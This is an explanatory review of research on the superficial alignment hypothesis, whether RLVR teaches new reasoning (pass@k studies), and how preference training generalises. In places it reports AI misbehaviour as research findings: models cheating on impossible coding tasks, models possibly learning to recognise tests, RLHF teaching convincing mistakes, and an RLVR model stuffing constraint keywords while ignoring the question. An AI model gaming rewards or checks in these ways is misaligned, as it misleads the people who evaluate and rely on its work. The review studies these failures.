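The two sides were using different meanings of "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a common measure. They treat a task T as a collection of possible inputs with a rule for scoring outputs, and define its complexity at a target score δ:

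C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program may also use a model's weights θ

A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can call a pretrained model might need only a short prompt. The difference in length is the information the model contains about the task. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks need only short programs once a pretrained model is available.

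Nobody can compute the shortest length in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. The researchers built three kinds:

- Data programs contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. The model itself compresses the examples. A token to which it gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand token costs about 10, so examples that the model could almost have written itself take up little space.
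- Parameter programs contain a small set of trained weights, called an adapter, to add to the model. Each weight normally costs 16 bits, though one version also learns how precisely to store the weights.
- Prompt programs contain a compressed prompt, either a few examples or a URIAL-style prompt that also explains the task.

The length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. Prompts usually did best among the shortest programs, data programs did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best among the longest.

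The experiments used early checkpoints of three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, taken after the first stage of pretraining. Without help, these checkpoints solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. Much larger programs barely improved on that.

Adding 3,992 bits to Olmo3 7B raised its English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. All three models needed more, slightly over 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "do not use commas". That is still tiny next to the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

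### What post-training changes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. No program got the untrained Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the best program for the pretrained version reached 67.6%. That program was about 625 kilobytes, and the best one for IFEval was about 3 megabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes hardly affected the scores, apparently because post-training had already produced most of the improvement that longer programs gave the pretrained version.

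For the pretrained SmolLM3, GSM8K accuracy levelled off only when the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, the size of the whole model. This figure probably exaggerates how much the model had to learn. The program came from fine-tuning every weight on a dataset of only about 4 megabytes, so a much smaller program containing the data and the training recipe could in principle recreate the same weights.

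The best scores also rose after post-training. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. If post-training only made existing abilities easier to reach, a suitable program should have obtained the higher scores from the pretrained model too. The search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed such a program. The comparison also overstates the effect of post-training, because the final SmolLM3 had gone through a middle stage of training on another 3.2 trillion tokens. Post-training data for both models also included material made for GSM8K and IFEval.

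### Which objections does the definition answer?

The definition is compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding because it includes the target score. A few hundred bytes can be enough for 72% on GSM8K even if 95% would take far more. But their main point still holds. Whether maths is superficial now depends on the score chosen, and the original prediction that a few examples would achieve everything that training can fails for reasoning tasks.

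Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for "superficial" because they know of no principled way to choose one. They instead report the whole curve of program lengths and scores. Two people can therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about whether 151 kilobytes is a small addition. The researchers' version of the hypothesis is hard to refute because it refers only to "relatively small" programs and "relatively high" performance.

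The definition also doesn't measure how much a short program matters in use. A 545-byte program took Olmo3 32B from failing most school maths problems to solving 72.2% of them. A similarly short program might unlock a dangerous ability, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to assess that risk before a developer releases a model's weights.

A short program can also involve a great deal of learning. A few kilobytes of code can contain the rules of chess and a procedure for learning by self-play, and with enough computing time it can produce a very strong player from scratch. The program's length doesn't include that computing time, so a short program shows that the training needed little outside information, but not that the training did little.

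### What follows for preference training

LIMA and the models trained by Hewitt and colleagues and by Raghavendra and colleagues had no preference training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared models before and after all of post-training, so their results don't isolate the effect of RLHF. The analysis of individual tokens is the closest to direct evidence of that effect, because the tuned version of Llama-2-7B had gone through RLHF. Lin and colleagues found similarly small changes, in similar words, in two models that had received only supervised fine-tuning. By that measure, RLHF did not obviously change the model more than supervised fine-tuning alone did, though the models' supervised training also differed.

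Preference training would probably count as a short program whatever it achieved. When people compare answers the model wrote, the program can regenerate those answers and needs to store only the prompts, the choices and the training code. The rankings behind InstructGPT contained at most about 76 kilobytes of information, half the size of the program that took Olmo3 32B to 78.4%.

Reinforcement learning can also achieve a lot with a tiny change to the model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used it to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. This result concerns maths problems, not human preferences, so it shows only that a high score is possible with a small update.

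The case for calling preference training superficial is strongest for safety and tone. With URIAL, Llama-2-70B's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.96 out of 5, almost level with the tuned version's 5.00. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changed only a base model's output layer, which made the model safe and non-toxic in its tests but left a gap on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to the output layer, and that training this layer alone gave neither short programs nor high scores. Their objection affects the conclusion about maths more than the one about safety.

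The hypothesis also does not easily explain why some abilities get worse after post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared the information inside models before and after post-training. It concludes that the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text they have read, but not for the model as a whole. After post-training, some models, including Gemma 3, had less of that information available at the point where they give their answer.

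A small number of safety examples may teach a model to handle only the obvious cases. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of declining a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to "slip something into" the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested a sedating medicine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues found that such failures were more likely when the harmful intent was implicit. LIMA could evidently refuse, so more training of this kind would mainly have to teach it when to refuse.

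## Can reinforcement learning with checkable answers go beyond the pretrained model?

RLVR is the form of reinforcement learning most likely to teach a language model something new, because it rewards only correct answers. It reliably raises the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt. In several experiments, however, the base model solved more problems than the trained one when both had hundreds of attempts per problem. Researchers still disagree about what this means.

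### How two pass@k curves can cross

If a model solves a problem with probability p in each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. The trained model always solves the first and never solves the second.

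| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 50% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 50% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50% |

The curves cross at 35 attempts. The trained model is far better for a single attempt, but the base model is the better choice for someone who can make 256 attempts and check the answers automatically, because it has the wider range of abilities by the sampling test.

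In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n

If a model answers a problem correctly in 2 of 256 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.8% and its pass@128 is 75%, so a couple of lucky guesses can make a problem look solved at large k.

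Training can make a model unable to solve a problem even without penalising the correct solution. Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the example, there is an 85% chance that all eight attempts at the second problem fail. When they do, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, while updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the crossing curves to a similar effect, in which training makes the model more certain of its usual approach before it has reinforced the rare correct one often enough.

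### The case that RLVR only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared such curves for maths, coding and maths problems with images. For maths, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. For coding and images, the starting models had already had other post-training. The models got at least 128 attempts per problem on every maths benchmark, and 1,024 on some benchmarks.

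The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In one part of a coding benchmark, the trained model failed four problems that its base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

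The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

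In the first 150 steps, the model's accuracy on test problems more than doubled, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4. At 128 problems per step, the full run went through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so much of the later drop in pass@256 may come from repeating a small set of problems.

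Less varied output explains part of the loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty, which one might expect to preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably.

Fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, raised pass@k at every number of attempts. This fits the earlier point that imitation can teach a model answers it would never have sampled. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods don't produce fundamentally new reasoning, but they leave open whether larger training runs or richer interaction with an environment could.

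### Few changed tokens

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. The base models wrote solutions to maths problems, and the researchers recorded where each trained version would have chosen a different token. In the detailed results, the choices differed at 1.03% to 3.96% of positions, though the paper's summary gives the range as 1% to 3%. The summary also reports that the trained model's choice was always among the base model's five most likely tokens, but in the detailed results it fell outside the top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. A 1,000-token solution would therefore contain about 10 to 40 changed tokens, with at most about one from outside the top five.

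The changes from reinforcement learning cluster at points where the base model spreads its probability across several possible next tokens. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning changed a 14-billion-parameter model's predictions at few tokens, while supervised fine-tuning changed them at many.

One of Akgül and colleagues' experiments is weaker than it appears because its result was guaranteed. They let the base model write a solution, replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and found that the accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. But both models always chose their most likely token, so the corrected text was the same text the trained model would have written on its own.

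Akgül and colleagues' training method provides better evidence. It uses a few hundred of the base model's own solutions to problems that the model sometimes gets right. Where the model is uncertain, the method makes tokens from correct solutions more likely and tokens from wrong ones less likely. They report that it matched or beat full reinforcement learning on six maths benchmarks, using tens of problems and minutes of training on a single processor. The method still needs checked answers, but its success with so little training suggests that most of the ability was already there, at least by the unlocking test.

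The small number of changed tokens is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example of a solution with 40 choices, the starting model got each choice right half the time. Every right token could therefore have been among its top two, yet the model would almost never have got all 40 choices right.

### Problems the base model never solved

In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning) that earlier results had been negative because experiments had often covered a single field, such as maths, and stopped before the model could properly explore. They reported that their trained model could solve some tasks that the base model never solved in any number of attempts they tested. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, summarise *ProRL* as finding new reasoning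 patterns while acknowledging a loss in reasoning capacity as measured by pass@k.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found gains and losses in the same training run. After each pass through the training data, the researchers retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, but the model increasingly failed others that it had been able to solve.

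A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 without any training. Some of the apparent gains could therefore be luck. A second experiment avoids this ambiguity by comparing pass@256 over whole benchmarks. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updates from problems that the model solved more often could lower it.

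The cleanest test would use a model whose pretraining is completely known. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions helped at first but then stopped improving it. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, though symbol rewriting is much simpler than competition maths.

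### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The maths results have another weakness, because a program that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

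Checking solutions is difficult, though. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct reaches the right answer despite two arithmetic errors, which cancel out. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. A separate 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times, and the researchers reviewed some of these checks by hand.

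The base model again caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training ended before that year's problems came out. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model needed only a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

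The paper also explains how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.34. Sound attempts average 0.56 above that and flawed ones 0.24 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This works as long as sound reasoning is right more often than flawed reasoning and the model already produces some of both, so by itself the argument describes only a change in how often the model uses reasoning it can already produce.

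The speed of the improvement also suggests elicitation. In the researchers' own training run, sound solutions to AIME 2024 problems became noticeably more common within 20 steps. The judge is also a small model that makes mistakes, and if it is more likely to accept flawed solutions written in the tidy style of models trained with RLVR, their measured lead would be too large.

Programs can be checked without such a judge, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The results on coding conflict. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up in coding too, but Wen, Liu and colleagues cite another group's paper, AceReason-Nemotron, which found a lasting advantage for its trained model on a newer coding benchmark.

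### Teaching a model to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided the question of what was in the pretraining data by inventing a task. Their experiment, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names. Suppose func_16 reverses a string and func_2 writes it twice.
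2. They showed the functions' definitions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had it work out the output for various inputs, and kept the correct solutions. They then removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so it had to memorise what each name meant.
3. They split the functions into two groups and applied reinforcement learning to nested pairs from the first group, such as func_2(func_16("abc")). The model saw no definitions and earned a reward only for the correct final string, in this case "cbacba".
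4. They tested the model on functions from the second group, nested up to six deep.

The model had therefore learned every function in the test but had never trained on a combination of them. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, it solved 64% of new pairs. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to around 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although it had trained on neither depth.

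A second copy of the model received reinforcement learning only on single functions. It solved about 90% of those but fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no deeper combinations. Applying one function after another with 90% reliability would have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, so the model lacked the ability to combine the functions.

A third copy was trained to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs. It reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples, so the example problems alone can't explain the gain. The researchers found that mistakes in combining functions became much rarer after reinforcement learning, and that most of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

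The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 16 from 3, 5 and 8. A model that had learned the basic operations of Countdown, but had practised combining operations only on strings, solved 35% of puzzles at the third level of difficulty.

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a new skill, as measured by pass@k (the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct), depends on how difficult the problems are. Yuan and colleagues found that it mainly reordered existing answers on problems the model already solved well. On harder combinations, where the starting model's pass@k was near zero, it raised pass@k substantially. They suggest that a benchmark mixing easy and hard problems can hide these gains.

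Llama had probably seen many nested function calls in ordinary code, so reinforcement learning might have connected an existing skill to some newly memorised functions. But imitation on the same problems failed to do this, so the skill was not easy to apply to the new functions.

### Why the experiments disagree

Starting ability explains only part of the conflict. Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 96.2% of the problems in MATH500, a common maths benchmark, within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 3.8 points. But the same model left 31% of Yue and colleagues' own test problems unsolved, and none of the six training algorithms they tried reduced that share by more than a fraction of a point.

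Some of those problems were probably too hard, since a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes moving that edge by ordering the training problems by difficulty. Learning to solve easier problems can make the steps of a harder one more reliable, until the model starts to produce complete solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues, from theory and experiment, that training on small tasks the model can solve builds longer chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce.

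The effect of training length is less straightforward than *ProRL* suggests. Longer training reduced pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' run, but that run kept reusing the same 2,000 problems. More training probably helps only if it keeps including problems that the model can't yet solve reliably.

The kind of problem in the training data also seems to matter a great deal. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills and often got above 69% on each, but the models usually failed when a problem needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on individual skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, though training on combined tasks improved the individual skills.

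*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing maths problems so that the answer to the first was needed for the second, then tested models on chains of three. After reinforcement learning on the joined problems, average accuracy was 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 78% for one with 30 billion, compared with 40% and 58% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. This shows better generalisation, but the comparison doesn't include the base models' pass@k, so it doesn't show that the solutions were out of reach before.

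Researchers disagree about whether supervised training must first include some combinations of skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), when the supervised examples included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it made no progress, even though the model had the separate skills. In Ma and Anand's program-writing experiments in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a few supervised examples that allowed no shortcuts taught the model to combine operations, and reinforcement learning only maintained that ability. Yuan and colleagues' model needed no supervised examples of combined string functions, but it started as a finished assistant that had probably already been trained on similar structures.

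Reinforcement learning has had less success with problems that need a different kind of solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate moving objects in boxes. The model learned to solve harder versions of the training tasks and to combine features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity. It still scored near zero on simulations with qualitatively different motion. The maths models in *OMEGA* also stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. So the best evidence for new abilities comes from models combining familiar steps in new ways.

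### Evidence from a trillion-parameter model

Almost all these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The closest to a test at frontier scale is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. In the first stage, the number of competition problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while its accuracy with one attempt continued to rise. The researchers describe this as discovery followed by sharpening.

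If that pattern is general, both sides could be right about different parts of training. A study that measured only the later part would find sharpening alone. But elicitation could also explain the early rise. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, and training rewarded it for using the required answer format. The researchers also raised the maximum length of its answers from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000 during training. Some problems may have become solvable because the model had learned to write longer answers.

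The quality of the pretrained model mattered too. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3% for a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model's score rose to 92.5% after the original base model was fine-tuned on shortened versions of its own successful solutions and then trained with more reinforcement learning.

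AIME scores have risen very fast since 2025. DAPO's developers reported just over 50% on AIME 2024 with their 32-billion-parameter model, and the trillion-parameter model reached 93.5% on the same problems after its second stage. Tang and colleagues list 98.3% on AIME 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because the pretrained models also changed.

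To separate what reinforcement learning contributed from what pretraining contributed, a developer would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, giving it many attempts at new problems and checking its reasoning. Developers of the strongest models seldom publish such comparisons. Even these would be hard to interpret if the pretraining data included worked solutions from earlier reasoning models, because a base model can learn by imitation what another model learned through reinforcement.

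### What carries over to RLHF

RLHF has the same difficulty finding new answers as reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Its objective has the same form, and it too can reward only what the model writes, so it can't reinforce a long solution that never appears in the samples. RLHF can also narrow the range of a model's answers, which would lower its pass@k even as its typical answer improved.

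The two rewards differ most when every attempt fails. A program gives eight wrong solutions the same zero, but a reward model will normally score them differently, so training continues. If those scores reflect how much of the work is right, RLHF could lead the model towards a solution it would never find through RLVR. But if they reflect how convincing the mistakes are, RLHF will teach the model to make more convincing mistakes, as happened when evaluators had too little time to check a long passage.

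The explanation of how RLVR improves reasoning also depends on the reward favouring sound attempts over flawed ones. In the earlier example, sound attempts succeeded 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. If human judges instead approved 70% of sound attempts and 65% of flawed ones, training would still favour sound reasoning, but much less strongly. If they approved flawed attempts more often than sound ones, perhaps because the flawed ones were easier to read, training would make the reasoning worse.

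Long training is riskier with a reward model for the same reason. The trillion-parameter model went through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, but an answer checker for maths stays about as accurate however long the run lasts. A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and longer training gives the language model more chances to learn answers that the reward model scores too highly. RLHF therefore can't simply adopt the longer runs that *ProRL* recommends unless people keep supplying new comparisons.

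These results don't rule out RLHF teaching a model to combine skills. Some preference training already labels its comparisons by the correct answer, which places it between RLHF and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. But Yuan and colleagues' model learned almost nothing about combining functions from rewards for single ones, so the requests in preference training would have to call for combinations, and the judges would have to notice when the model got them right. Judges could plausibly do so for a request such as summarising a report in French for a child, where a reader can easily see whether the answer meets every condition, but they are much less likely to manage it for a long proof or a large program.

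## Does preference training carry over to instructions it never covered?

Preference data covers a tiny fraction of what people later ask an assistant to do, and the rest can be unfamiliar in three ways. Suppose preference training has taught a model to write good summaries of Reddit posts. A user may ask for a summary of a news article instead, which is a familiar task on a new subject. They may want every third word to be in French, which is a new kind of constraint. Or they may ask for three spelling mistakes, which goes against a habit the training reinforced.

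The evidence that preference training carries over is most favourable for instructions on new subjects, where models trained with RLHF have kept their lead over models trained only by imitation. Models fail much more often when an instruction sets a new kind of constraint or contradicts their habits, but some of these failures disappear when the model gets more attempts or the prompt is arranged differently.

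### Familiar tasks on new subjects

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on inputs unlike the training data. All their main models started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For summarisation, they used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested the models on Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

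The instruction-following experiments used existing models from a project called AlpacaFarm and three test sets. One contained new instructions generated in the same way as the training data, and another, AlpacaEval, drew on a range of other datasets. The hardest, Sequential Instructions, contained requests with several steps, which often built on one another. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

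RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on every test set, but a model can do better everywhere without generalising better. If RLHF's win rate fell from 60% to 40% on new inputs and SFT's fell from 45% to 25%, RLHF would still be ahead, but both would have lost 20 points. Kirk and colleagues therefore measured the drop as well. It was similar for both methods on news articles and on AlpacaEval, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. RLHF's drop was much smaller than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions.

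The claim that RLHF generalises better therefore depends heavily on one test set. The judge may also have favoured the RLHF models simply because they tended to write longer answers.

The researchers also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 drafts and the reward model picks one. In summarisation, this beat RLHF on both Reddit posts and news. The SFT model could therefore already write better news summaries than RLHF typically produced, but it didn't usually do so on the first attempt. In instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three test sets. Either good answers were too rare to turn up in 16 drafts or the reward model failed to pick them.

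The reward model also worked well on news summaries, predicting people's choices 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for Reddit summaries. People also agreed with one another less about the news summaries. The ability to judge summaries seems to have carried over better than the ability to write them. If that holds more widely, developers could run the reinforcement learning step on new subjects without collecting new comparisons.

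RLHF made the summaries less varied. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, those from the RLHF model were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from the SFT model. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Raising the KL penalty reduced both quality and variety.

Better generalisation may not require a loss of variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a variant of RLHF designed to produce more varied answers. On MT-Bench, which differed from the training data, all three models trained this way gave more varied answers than their ordinary RLHF counterparts and got higher scores from GPT-4.

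Supervised fine-tuning may also generalise better with different data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that models memorised their training examples largely because every example used the same prompt wording. With varied prompts and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on changed instructions and harder problems, though the study covered only two decision-making tasks and two base models. A theoretical analysis in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model, supervised fine-tuning generalises to new problems when its examples cover the required solution methods often enough.

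None of Kirk and colleagues' test sets targeted new languages, where the evidence from InstructGPT is only anecdotal.

### Good conduct outside the training subjects

Developers also want good conduct to carry over, so that a model trained to be honest about medicine is also honest about its code. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They had a language model write conversations that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in one of 12 fields, including health, law and engineering.

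Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, the assistant has cited a trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the user, who is about to publish a blog post, can't find. The criteria require the assistant to withdraw the claim clearly and not to invent any citations.

The researchers replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement learning run with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on only standard data with the same compute. The reward for the new conversations came from the written criteria, not human comparisons, so this wasn't RLHF in the strict sense.

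The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Some of those evaluations covered the same fields as the training conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model whose added conversations were all about health, and tested it on 19 evaluations outside health. It beat the comparison model on 17, with an average gain of 11.3 points. One evaluation used impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, and the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. In the reverse experiment, a model whose added conversations excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

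Rewarding the traits significantly improved scores on seven of ten representative evaluations, but when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, none improved significantly. Ordinary preference training often rewards general helpfulness, so this result is a reason to doubt that it would improve conduct as broadly by itself.

Part of the gain came with more caution, as refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Among questions both models answered, the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

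The effect was also smaller on realistic inputs. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT-style traffic or other production sources. The average gain on these was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have become better at recognising tests, or the evaluations may have differed in how much room they left for improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues think the production results make the first explanation less plausible but don't rule it out.

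They also acknowledge that evaluations on different subjects may depend on the same underlying trait. Honesty in a health conversation and honesty about a coding task may be one tendency, in which case the model wasn't learning anything new for the coding task. This would still be useful to developers, who want this kind of transfer. A shared tendency also fits the finding that the model did not become measurably better at following instructions in general. The model scored 17.6% on an instruction-following test and the comparison model scored 16.4%, a difference well within the range of chance.

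### New constraints on the answer

People often attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit or a list of words to include. IFEval tests 25 kinds of constraints that a short program can check. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned to follow those 25 kinds of constraint but not constraints in general. They wrote 58 new ones for a benchmark called IFBench, which has 300 prompts. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires it to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

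The low scores don't prove that the models had overfitted to IFEval, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints. Counting statements and questions while writing is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model that has seen neither constraint before.

A better test keeps the constraint and changes only its details. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested it on limits between 1 and 20, with similar changes to other constraints. It consistently did worse than a second model trained on the same ranges as the test. A third model, trained on wider ranges that included the tested ones, did about as well as the second, and often better. So the models learned something specific to the values they were trained on, and more varied values helped.

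To teach the skill more broadly, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints for training, none of which appear in IFBench. They combined these with the IFEval constraints, often putting several in one prompt, and trained with RLVR. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. AlpacaEval measures a judge model's approval.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
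|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR on constraints | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| The same, with a reward model added to the RLVR reward | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

General preference training with DPO improved performance on new constraints by about 5 points. RLVR on varied constraints added another 19, which is good evidence that the skill can carry over. But RLVR also raised the IFEval score, so the gap between familiar and new constraints only narrowed from about 56 points to 48.

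Despite this gain, some answers satisfied the constraints while ignoring the request, because RLVR rewarded only the constraints. One prompt was a question about how a flower shop should set its prices, with instructions to include certain keywords, write at least 972 words and highlight some of the text. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never answered the question.

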